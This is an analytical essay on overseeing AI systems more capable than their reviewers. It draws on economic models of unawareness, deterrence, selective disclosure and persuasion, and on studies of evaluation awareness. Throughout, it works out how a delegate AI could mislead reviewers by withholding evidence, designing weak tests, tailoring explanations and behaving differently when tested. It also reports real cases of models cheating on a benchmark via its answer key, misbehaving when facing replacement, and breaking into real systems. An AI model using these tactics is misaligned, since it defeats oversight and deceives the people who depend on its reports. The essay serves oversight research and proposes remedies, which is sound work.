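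In this model, the delegate can only gain as the principal's ignorance grows. The delegate can always mention an option but cannot make the principal forget one, so when the principal is less aware, the delegate keeps all its earlier choices and gains some new ones. The model therefore connects a gap in awareness between the two parties to higher rents, which is the kind of link Hanson asked for.

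Auster and Pavoni also asked about 1,400 Italian investors what their advisers had offered them. Less knowledgeable investors reported shorter menus of products and perceived the products as more extreme. This fits the model, although advisers might also shorten a menu to avoid confusing a beginner.

*Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) models investors who delegate projects to an expert. In the model, investors who are unaware of more possible events tend to delegate more projects, which gives the expert more reason to keep them unaware. An investor who already knows about most of the possible events learns about all of them.

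Some agents do better by disclosing information to the principal. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), by Francetich and Schipper, describes a case in which every type of agent chooses to tell the principal about a type that the principal had not thought of. The result depends on what each side believes about the other, and with different beliefs some agents would stay silent.

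Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, asks how a principal could get an expert to reveal everything. In one example, an investor picks one of three assets through a broker who earns more on some than on others. The exchange rate is favourable half the time, but the investor does not know that the rate matters.

| Asset | Investor's gain if the rate is favourable | Investor's gain if it is unfavourable | Broker's gain either way |
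|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The investor knows only the averages and picks B, which gives the investor 3 and the broker 2. If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor would ask for A when the rate was favourable and B otherwise. That would give the investor 5 and the broker 1, so the broker keeps quiet.

In Piermont's solution, the investor promises to keep B unless the broker agrees to a replacement. The broker can then explain exchange rates without risk. With these payoffs, the investor's best proposal that the broker will accept is C when the rate is favourable and B otherwise, which gives the investor 4 and the broker 3. Piermont proves that every scheme that gets the expert to reveal everything is equivalent to one of this kind.

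The expert still collects a rent, and can increase it by revealing information slowly. Suppose the investor had started with A and had not known about B either. If the broker revealed everything at once, the investor would get 5 and the broker 1. By mentioning B first and exchange rates later, the broker would get 3 and the investor 4.

This scheme would be awkward to use on an AI because it gives the delegate a veto over changes to its instructions, and developers want to be able to correct a model whether or not it agrees. The scheme also assumes that the investor can judge the value of whatever the broker reveals. A reviewer who cannot follow an AI's explanation may learn that a new option exists without knowing whether it is any good.

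These models support Hanson's view that economists could study unawareness. They also support Christiano's view of the direction of the effect, since rents can rise as the principal knows less. The models do not produce catastrophes, largely because the principal permits only actions it can name. Auster and Pavoni note that a principal who instead lists forbidden actions is exposed to any action missing from the list. A company that gives an AI a list of permitted tools gets some of the same protection, but a single item such as "run any program" can cover a vast number of actions nobody at the company has thought of.

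Economists still disagree about how far AI needs new theory. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) sides mostly with Hanson. It argues that each feature that makes AI agents hard to manage can also arise with people or firms, although these features are especially likely to occur together in AI. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn against simply relabelling the humans in existing models as AI. Developers cannot be sure what an AI is optimising for. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it also suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin.

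The burden of proof Hanson sets therefore seems too heavy. Economists' findings are good evidence about delegates whose options the principal understands and whose misconduct somebody can punish. When a delegate doesn't meet those conditions, the findings give little reason to expect either modest rents or a disaster.

### What would deter an AI

Punishment becomes harder as detection becomes less likely. Suppose a delegate gains g from a false report, the reviewer catches a false report with probability p, and a delegate who is caught pays a penalty F. On average, misreporting pays if

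g > p × F

The penalty must therefore be at least g/p to deter a false report. If the reviewer catches half of all false reports, a penalty of 2g is enough. If a more capable delegate hides false reports so well that the reviewer catches only one in a hundred, the penalty has to be 100g. For a contractor who could gain $1 million by cheating, the fine would have to be $100 million instead of $2 million, and many contractors could not pay it.

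Average detection rates can also be misleading. Suppose a reviewer checks half of all reports thoroughly and ignores the rest. If the delegate cannot tell which reports the reviewer will check, a penalty of 2g deters misreporting. If it can tell, it will misreport only where p is close to zero, and no penalty will deter it there. A penalty that deters one delegate may therefore fail to deter another that is better at predicting its reviewer.

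Large penalties also require a reviewer who rarely punishes honest reports. If the reviewer does so with probability q, misreporting pays whenever g exceeds (p − q) × F. With p at 1% and q at 0.5%, the penalty has to be at least 200g, and at 200g an honest delegate loses g on average through false accusations. If the reviewer punishes honest and false reports equally often, p equals q and no penalty, however large, deters misreporting.

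All of this assumes that the delegate cares about F. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* why each of the usual ways to manage a delegate may fail with AI. Bonuses and fines work on people because people want money, but an AI pursues whatever its training has led it to pursue. Developers could try to make an AI value money of its own, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. If an AI valued its freedom, so that confinement would punish it, it would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

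Kolt adds that incentives are meant to correct bad motives, while AI agents often cause harm through incompetence. This objection matters less for an AI far more capable than its reviewers. Kolt's doubts about monitoring matter more, since people struggle to supervise systems that are built to outperform them and work much faster. Dismissal, the usual last resort, may be too disruptive if the AI runs something important, and a capable AI might resist it.

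Some penalties may still work. A threat can deter an AI that feels nothing, as long as the threat changes what the AI does. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) counts a contract as an incentive only if it changes the AI's behaviour, and proposes measuring how strongly that behaviour responds to consequences such as losing its memory or reputation. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages. A reviewer could test such ideas by varying the stakes, much as in the test for bias, though the AI might also recognise this test.

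Rauba and colleagues are more optimistic than Kolt about using economists' tools, because they think AI agents already develop goals of their own, such as avoiding replacement. The threat of replacement might therefore deter them. But Rauba and colleagues also cite simulations in which models from several companies misbehaved when facing replacement. An AI that expects a truthful report to get it replaced has more to gain from lying, so the threat can raise g as well as F.

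Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that AI might need less policing than people. Most people dislike work, whereas developers might be able to design an AI's goals so that it has no wish to shirk. Monitoring would then be unnecessary, but a reviewer who cannot tell what the AI is optimising for cannot know whether the design worked.

Otherwise, the reviewer can limit what the AI can do or try to raise p. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats built-in limits and human review as the main remedies left, and describes a trade-off between them. If people let an agent take more actions without asking, they have less to review, but more can go wrong.

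Inspection can sometimes work even when the reviewer does not understand the task. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers a customer who pays an AI company for answers but cannot see which model produced them. If the customer can afford an inspection that reveals the model, the company gains nothing by substituting a cheaper one. In the paper's experiments, the most capable and expensive model was worth paying for only when the customer could inspect. According to the paper, inspection can also let the company earn more. But this inspection reveals only which model did the work, so a false answer from the right model would pass.

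Fining the company instead gives it a reason to look for misconduct by its model, but if the model is good at hiding misconduct, the company has the same low probability p of detecting it.

### Hinton's question

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, doubts that people could control a much more intelligent AI. He often asks for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* reproduces an exchange in which he put this question to the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz, who answered "Zero". Hinton has offered one example himself, a baby controlling its mother.

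This argument has the same weakness as Armstrong's list of monarchs. A count of examples means little unless we know how many chances there were, and no species has yet designed, trained and tested something more intelligent than itself. Humans control other animals, but no other animal helped decide how humans turned out.

A baby gets its way because its mother cares about it, not because it checks what she does, so its influence is also very different from oversight. Hinton has drawn the same conclusion about AI. Egypt Independent quotes him as saying that people must make AI care about them more than it cares about itself, and that they might manage it "because we're still in control". People would still need a way to check whether they had succeeded before they gave up that control.

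Other critics, Withers and Burt (2025), offer slavery and political oppression as counterexamples in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*, a pair of letters to The Guardian. Slave owners and dictators did not have to be more intelligent than the people they controlled, because they could rely on weapons and laws. But any gap in intelligence was small, so these cases mostly show that power can come from something other than intelligence.

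States and corporations are a better test, because they can do things that no individual could do or fully understand. No single person could design and build an airliner, yet courts, shareholders and voters have real but imperfect control over the organisations that do. Corporations also share some of the features that make AI hard to punish. Kolt notes that the legal scholar Lawrence Solum raised the problem of punishing artificial agents decades ago and said it applies to corporations too.

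This refutes the claim that the less capable can never control the more capable, but the control works largely because corporations consist of people. A judge who cannot understand a company can still question its engineers one at a time, and each of them has a career to protect and may disagree with the company on moral grounds. The people inside an organisation think about as fast as those outside it, and keeping a big secret usually takes the cooperation of many people.

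An AI far more capable than its reviewers might have no parts that can act independently, as a corporation's employees can. A thousand copies of one model may work as fast as a large company, but they may all have the same goals, so questioning a second copy is much less useful than questioning a second engineer. A reviewer may be able to examine a model's internals, which no court can do with an engineer. But if a corporation replaced most of its employees with copies of one model, it would lose the people who used to refuse orders, testify and leak documents, and the law could still treat it exactly as before.

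## Selective disclosure by a delegate that predicts the reviewer

When nobody inside an organisation will talk, its reviewer has to rely on what the organisation chooses to show. A capable AI might predict what a reviewer would conclude from each log, test result or remark, and pass on only the ones that helped its case. Economists have modelled selective disclosure since the early 1980s, usually with a company or a seller as the delegate. In the simplest models, the delegate cannot hide anything even though it predicts its reviewer perfectly.

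### Why withholding can fail

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in which a delegate can hold evidence back but cannot fake it. The delegate wants the highest possible rating, and the reviewer wants to rate it accurately. In these models, a delegate with poor evidence can't pass as average by keeping quiet, because delegates with above-average evidence would disclose it, and the reviewer would infer that a silent delegate is below average.

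Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* uses students' grades to show why this fails. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and each student decides whether to show theirs to an employer. If only students above 3.8 do so, the employer will assume that the rest average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by showing their grades. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 show theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until all but the very worst students show their grades and the employer correctly reads silence as a 2.0.

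Unravelling happens because students can predict the employer. A student with a 2.9 GPA discloses it after working out what the employer would infer from silence, and a delegate with superhuman insight into its reviewer would reach the same conclusion. Being able to predict the reviewer is therefore not enough on its own to defeat review.

But the argument also requires the reviewer to know that the evidence exists, be able to verify it, and assume the worst when it is missing. Disclosing must be no burden to the delegate either. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the burden is equivalent to losing 0.05 of quality, the worst tenth of delegates will stay silent. An AI can write up its evidence with almost no effort, so the burden is a poor excuse for its silence, although somebody still has to read what it writes.

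Verification matters most. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) contrasts these models with Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, in which the delegate can say anything without penalty, whatever it knows. Suppose such a delegate always wants a rating 0.1 higher than it deserves. The reviewer cannot believe an exact figure, because the delegate would inflate it, but a vaguer report can still be credible. If the delegate can report only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", the reviewer will rate it 0.15 or 0.65, the average of each range. A delegate that deserves exactly 0.3 would like a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so any delegate that deserves less than 0.3 prefers to report honestly that it is below 0.3.

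If the delegate wants a rating 0.25 or more above what it deserves, even this stops working. A delegate that wants the highest possible rating will say whatever earns it, so the reviewer learns nothing. An AI's claim that it has tested its code thoroughly is just as uninformative unless the reviewer can look at the tests. Being able to check claims solves only part of the problem. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) found that a language model lied less but left out more when the recipient could check every claim it made.

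### When the reviewer does not know what the delegate knows

The employer in Smith's example knows that every student has grades, but a reviewer often cannot tell whether a delegate has any evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One of his answers is that investors do not know whether the manager has the information. A manager who knows nothing cannot prove it, so investors cannot distinguish that manager from one who is hiding bad news.

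Suppose a delegate's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the delegate has evidence of it with probability q. It shows the evidence if its quality is above some threshold t and otherwise says nothing. Two groups therefore stay silent. A share 1 − q of delegates have no evidence, and their quality averages 0.5. Another share qt have evidence but withhold it because their quality is below t, and their quality averages t/2.

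A delegate exactly at the threshold must get the same rating whether it speaks or not, so t has to equal the average quality of everyone who is silent:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives (1 − q)t + qt²/2 = (1 − q)/2. When q is 0.9, t is about 0.24, and when q is 0.5, t is about 0.41. When delegates have evidence more often, silence looks worse, so fewer of them benefit from staying silent.

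A reviewer who knows q will overrate some silent delegates and underrate others, but will be right on average. The delegate does better if the reviewer underestimates q. Suppose the reviewer believes q is 0.5 when it is 0.9. The reviewer rates silent delegates at 0.41, so the delegate hides everything below 0.41, and the true average quality of silent delegates is about 0.27.

| How often the delegate really has evidence | Rating of silence by a reviewer who knows this | True average of silence if the reviewer believes 50% and rates it 0.41 |
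|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

In this example, the delegate benefits because the reviewer underestimates how much it knows. The delegate does not lie, and it predicts the reviewer no better than the students predicted the employer.

A capability gap does the most damage here. An experienced engineer has a fair idea of what a junior colleague should have noticed in a piece of code, and will be suspicious if the colleague's report leaves it out. The same engineer may have no idea what a far more capable AI would have noticed. Reviewers will also tend to err in the dangerous direction, by underestimating what the AI noticed. For example, a reviewer used to last year's model, which found perhaps half of the serious problems, will be too reassured when a new model that finds nearly all of them reports none.

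A delegate also has a reason to seem less knowledgeable than it is, since that keeps the reviewer's estimate of q low. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* models an AI's related incentive to underperform on a test that will decide whether it gets deployed.

Reviewers who see many cases have some protection, because a wrong belief about q leads to wrong predictions. A reviewer who believes that q is 0.5 should expect the delegate to be silent in about 71% of cases. If q is really 0.9, it will be silent in only 47%. A reviewer who tracks how often the delegate is silent can therefore notice that it knows more than it seemed to. The delegate could hide this by also withholding some of its good evidence, but it would get lower ratings in those cases. Someone reviewing a single important decision can't make this comparison.

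### Whether people are suspicious enough of silence

Even a reviewer who knows what the delegate knows has to draw the right conclusion when the delegate leaves something out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then had to act. The researchers also asked the players to state their beliefs, to see whether a player who acted oddly had misjudged the other.

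Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, so the information did not fully unravel. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be lenient, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out. The receivers' actions matched their stated beliefs, so their mistake was in what they believed silence meant.

Ordinary people playing a simple game could thus predict a reviewer's leniency well enough to exploit it, and there is little reason to expect a highly capable AI to do worse. Even a little leniency can also make the reviewer greatly overrate silent delegates. Suppose every delegate has evidence and quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the reviewer rates silence at 0.3, every delegate below 0.3 will stay silent, and their average quality will be 0.15. Whatever rating the reviewer gives silence, the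 average quality of the silent delegates will be half that rating.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism in receivers who did not get repeated feedback. Many people who review an AI's work are in the same position, because they never learn what it left out. A company could give them feedback by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the silent cases and telling the reviewers the results.

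Outside the laboratory, delegates can disclose more than the theory predicts. Smith points out that managers often volunteer bad news, and cites a 2020 study which found that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often they do it. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue them for staying silent. These motives may not influence an AI, for the same reasons that fines may not.

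### Choosing the test

A delegate that designs the tests can mislead a reviewer even if it reports every result honestly. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the delegate commits to a test before anyone knows the outcome. Frechette (2017) uses this commitment to distinguish the model from Crawford and Sobel's and from the disclosure models.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the outcome in full.

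Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict only those 30. The investigation that gets the prosecutor the most convictions incriminates all 30 and also 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, and clears the other 40. An incriminating result then means that the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions, but convicting is still a reasonable response to the result.

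The investigation does not make the judge right more often. She correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right in 70 cases out of 100. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI whose work is safe 30% of the time and whose reviewer approves anything at least 50% likely to be safe. If the AI chooses a test that all the safe work and three sevenths of the unsafe work will pass, it wins approval 60% of the time without falsifying any results. It only has to know the reviewer's threshold and find a test that passes the right share of unsafe work. A reviewer who knows less about the work than the AI does may not notice that the test is weak.

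Scepticism about silence does not help the judge here. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome would be the same if the prosecutor could hide results, as long as the judge knew which investigation the prosecutor had chosen and could verify whatever she was shown. Withholding would unravel, as it did with the grades, but she would still have only the same poor investigation.

Sellers of goods face a similar temptation. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that when sellers decide what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A buyer who sees only a pass cannot tell an excellent product from one that barely passed.

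A reviewer may also not know how many tests the delegate ran. Suppose half of an AI's work is sound, and a test passes 90% of sound work and 20% of faulty work. A pass on a single test raises the chance that the work is sound to 82%. Now suppose the AI can run the test up to ten times, with independent results, and show the reviewer only one pass. Faulty work would pass at least once 89% of the time, so the pass the reviewer sees raises the chance only to about 53%.

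*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a delegate that runs one public test and can then run more in private. The paper gives the example of drug companies, which must register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug is approved. American law requires them to report the results of all trials, but only 40.9% of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline. Merck delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

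If the reviewer knows exactly how many extra tests the delegate could run, the delegate can clear itself of suspicion by running that many uninformative tests and publishing them all. This proves that it had no capacity left for a test it might want to hide. If the reviewer does not know the number, suspicion can harm the delegate. Suppose a public test leaves the reviewer 50% sure that a product is good, so the product gets a middling rating. The delegate could secretly run a conclusive test and publish the result only if it was favourable. A reviewer who expects this will mark down a delegate that publishes nothing more.

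This suspicion need not limit the prosecutor. The prosecutor gains nothing from another secret test, because an incriminating result already secures a conviction and a result that clears the defendant is conclusive. Dai and colleagues show that the prosecutor can still get the 60% conviction rate no matter how uncertain the judge is about hidden tests.

### Choosing the interpretation

A reviewer who takes away the delegate's control over tests and results might still leave it free to explain them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who can only explain facts that everyone can see.

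An entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded, and an investor wants to know how likely a sixth is to succeed. Suppose all six companies in fact have the same chance of success, and the investor initially thought every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. The record then implies a 57% chance for the sixth company. But the entrepreneur says that something changed after the second failure, so only the three successes should count. Counting only those gives an 80% chance.

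The investor could choose between the two explanations by asking which one fits the record better. This exact sequence of failures and successes has a probability of 1.7% under the true explanation and 8.3% under the entrepreneur's. The false explanation fits much better because the entrepreneur saw the record first and put the break where it would fit best.

An investor who had thought of this could do better. Suppose the investor starts out 50% confident that nothing changed and divides the other 50% equally among the four places where a break could fall. Weighing all five explanations by how well they fit gives a forecast of about 70%, which is still too high but much closer to the truth. But the investor must be able to list the explanations that the entrepreneur could have offered. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people cannot do this and depend on experts for explanations to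 judge. The assumption seems a little harsh for investors, but it describes a reviewer facing a far more capable AI quite well.

A longer track record does not necessarily help anyone who relies on it to judge an AI, since it contains more places where the AI can claim that something changed. If a model fails on two tasks and then succeeds on three, it might say that the first two were unusual, and this explanation may well fit the facts better than the truth does.

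A persuader's ability to mislead is limited, because an explanation that fits the facts well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising facts should not change anyone's mind much. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, nobody could use a single successful free throw to argue that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, because successful free throws are common and players like James are extremely rare. Reviewers are easiest to mislead when the true explanation fits the facts badly, as it often does when chance strongly affects the results.

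A persuader does better by sending each listener a tailored private message than by sending all of them the same public one. An AI that talks to an engineer, a manager and an auditor separately could give each a different account of the same incident. Requiring it to give all three the same written account would remove that advantage.

The persuader does not need to know what the evidence will be. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a sender who supplies one or more interpretations beforehand, without controlling or knowing what the receiver will observe. This could weaken an independent channel of evidence. For example, an AI that cannot alter its server logs might still tell the reviewer in advance that a certain kind of error message is harmless.

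### Rules for the reviewer to set in advance

Most of the remedies these models suggest are rules that the reviewer can set before any evidence arrives, so the reviewer can benefit from the models without out-thinking the delegate.

The most valuable of these is for the reviewer to choose the tests. If the judge could design the investigation, she would choose a perfectly accurate one and be right about all 100 defendants. If only the delegate knows how to design a test, the reviewer can still require stronger evidence. Suppose the judge had committed to convict only if guilt was at least 90% likely. The prosecutor's best investigation would then incriminate the 30 guilty defendants and about three innocent ones, and the judge would be right in about 97 cases. DeMarzo and colleagues similarly find that when sellers in a market choose the tests, a social planner could improve the outcome by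 raising the standard for certification.

Requiring more confidence before approval only works if the evidence can provide it. If the best possible test of an AI's work could make a reviewer at most 80% sure that the work was safe, a reviewer who required 90% would reject everything, including the 30% that was safe.

The next remedy is fixed reporting, in which the reviewer requires the same items in every report, such as every test the AI ran, how many times it ran each one, and any known problems. The reviewer can also decide before the results arrive what would count as a failure, so that nobody can explain one away afterwards. An AI with something to hide must then leave a visible gap or write something false, and false statements are usually easier to detect and penalise than omissions. But a form covers only what its designer thought to ask about, so it doesn't help with options the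 reviewer has never heard of. In the models of unawareness, a delegate may prefer not to mention such options.

The reviewer also has to decide how to treat work presented without evidence. Suppose work is worth approving if its expected quality is at least 0.4, and the AI has evidence of quality for half of its work. It shows the evidence when the quality is above 0.4 and otherwise withholds it. Work presented without evidence still averages 0.41, so a reviewer who judges each case on its merits will approve everything, including the 40% of work whose quality is below 0.4. Each decision is reasonable, but the review is nominal, and the AI has no reason to keep better records.

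Now suppose the reviewer announces that it will reject any work that comes without evidence. It no longer accepts any work below the bar, but it also rejects good work that lacks evidence, which makes up 30% of all the AI's work. If the rule leads the AI to provide evidence for 90% of its work, these wrongful rejections fall to 6%.

The rule of rejecting undocumented work is hardest to keep at the beginning, when each undocumented piece still looks worth approving, so the reviewer will be tempted to make exceptions. Once the AI documents 90% of its work, the rest averages only about 0.27 if the AI is still hiding its failures, so the reviewer would want to reject it anyway.

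*Testing under Information Manipulation* (Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, 2021) analyses when this kind of strictness helps the reviewer. In its model, both good and bad delegates can work to make their evidence look better. If bad delegates are common and strictness mainly discourages them, the reviewer should commit to a harsher standard than would seem best once the evidence has arrived. If strictness mainly affects how hard good delegates try, a reviewer who expects mostly bad delegates should instead be more lenient.

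In 2011, when the NSA left out an estimate of how many domestic messages it had collected, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court held the omission against the agency and made a high estimate of its own.

Wrongful rejections probably do less harm with an AI than with a person or a company. Nobody loses a career over them, and the AI can often redo the work and keep better records. The rule most affects good work that the AI has no way of proving to its reviewer, and as the capability gap grows, that may come to include much of the AI's best work.

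## Behaving and answering differently for reviewers

Even a reviewer who chooses the tests can learn very little from them if the model behaves well only during testing. People also behave differently when observed, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares this effect with the behavior of some AI models.

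To defeat a test by behaving differently during it, a model has to recognise the test and act on that recognition. It may recognise the test without changing its behaviour. A model can also shape all its answers to what a reviewer will accept, without considering whether it is being tested.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Nayan and colleagues which found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. Evidence that a model has one of these abilities is therefore only weak evidence that it has the others.

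### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether its main purpose was to get a task done or to measure the model. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

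The researchers summarised each model's performance as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three tests score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real conversations score 0.6 and 0.2, the test has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 1.

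The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three closed model families, the newest model tested scored highest. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83, for example, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. All three companies have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher.

Asking a model about tests may make it more suspicious of everything it reads. If its suspicion rises equally for tests and real use, the AUROC stays the same, because it depends only on how the transcripts are ranked. But the question might raise suspicion more for ambiguous transcripts than for obvious ones, and Li and colleagues could not rule this out.

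They did find two other sources of error that probably affected earlier measurements. One was the model that had produced the real conversations. When six models judged one another's transcripts, all six rated those of Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A benchmark that took its real conversations mostly from Claude would therefore make every model seem better at spotting tests. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and having another model rewrite up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. The researchers recommend using real conversations from the same model family as the model being studied, or applying a statistical correction.

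The other was the choice of questions. An earlier study had picked five questions that worked well on one OpenAI model and used them on all the others, which understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. The wording can matter a great deal for a single model. GPT-5.4 almost never identified certain coding and office tasks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind them, but it nearly always did when they asked where the same transcripts came from.

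Even an AUROC of 0.8 weakens deterrence. Suppose a reviewer thoroughly checks half of a model's reports, so that a penalty of twice the gain from cheating would deter it. Suppose also that the model recognises 80% of the checks and mistakes 20% of the unchecked reports for checked ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.8. Only one in five of the reports it takes to be unchecked is actually checked. If it cheats only on those reports, the penalty has to be five times the gain to deter it.

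That calculation assumes the model recognises checks during its work as well as it does when asked about a finished transcript. Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. They also assume that models answer these questions honestly, which nobody has tested.

### Recognition and what models say about it

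Whether a model recognizes a test also depends on how realistic the test is. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The institute found no confirmed sabotage, and the models had trouble telling its scenarios from real use.

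This was easier for Claude Opus 4.6. Its system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, includes the institute's results for it and two earlier models.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions unprompted that it may be in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations (guessing gives 50%) | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Identifies a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

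The newer Opus model was better than the older one at recognising tests, but it mentioned them almost four fifths less often. A reviewer who only counted these mentions would have concluded that test awareness had fallen by that much.

Some researchers instead look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The translations suggested that the model identified the situation as a test in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to the research.

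It is hard to know how far to trust such readings, because nobody knows for certain what a model has recognised but not mentioned. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, addressed this by training an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answers whenever it believes it is in a test. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that do this, then trained it further to use the sign without discussing tests in its reasoning.

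The model's use of the sign seems to depend on something like a belief that it is being tested. When the researchers told the model that it belonged to the invented family, it used the sign on 99.7% of questions from a standard knowledge exam but on only 5% of a set of harmful requests. When they also told it that it was in an evaluation, it used the sign on 94.3% of the harmful requests. When they told it that it was not in an evaluation, it used the sign less than 1% of the time on every set of prompts they tried.

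Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether three kinds of method could predict the sign from the model's internal activity. They tried many versions of each method, and the best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts. On one set, none of these best versions did better than chance. This was a fairly easy case, since the model relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. But they tested only one model, which had an artificial habit, and the methods might work better on awareness that arises naturally.

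Anthropic used a version of one of these methods, an "activation oracle" that describes a model's internal activity in words, to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. It reported very high rates for one contrived scenario. These rates are hard to interpret, but they support the institute's finding that the model's silence is weak evidence about what it has noticed.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broke into real systems. A model that believes it is in a test can therefore still cause harm.

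### Acting on the recognition

The clearest example of a model recognizing a test and acting on that recognition involved cheating. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that it happened while Opus 4.6 was working through BrowseComp, a set of very specific questions that test web research. As Vishwarupe and colleagues recount, the model noticed that the questions looked like a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. Its score therefore did not measure ordinary research skill.

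Models may also behave better in tests than elsewhere, which is more worrying for safety. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models noticing the tests.

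In a related experiment on Opus 4.6, Anthropic researchers recorded how the model's internal activity differed between prompts describing a test and prompts describing a conversation, then partly suppressed the difference. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by helping with misuse and following harmful instructions from an operator. It still misbehaved less than Sonnet 4.5 did without intervention. Three other ways of suppressing awareness of being tested had much smaller effects.

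In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the suppression made no difference and misconduct stayed near zero. This is mildly reassuring, but a check on the blackmail scenario found that the model still silently recognised the test fairly often, so it may have been aware of the test when it behaved well.

Anthropic also offered an innocent explanation for the increase in misuse. Considering whether a request is a test may be part of how a model works out whether the request is harmful, in which case it would do the same with real users. Feng and colleagues identified the 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, whose activity changed most when the model wrote that it was in a test, and held them at their usual level. The model almost stopped mentioning tests but also refused fewer harmful requests, which makes this kind of experiment even harder to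 interpret.

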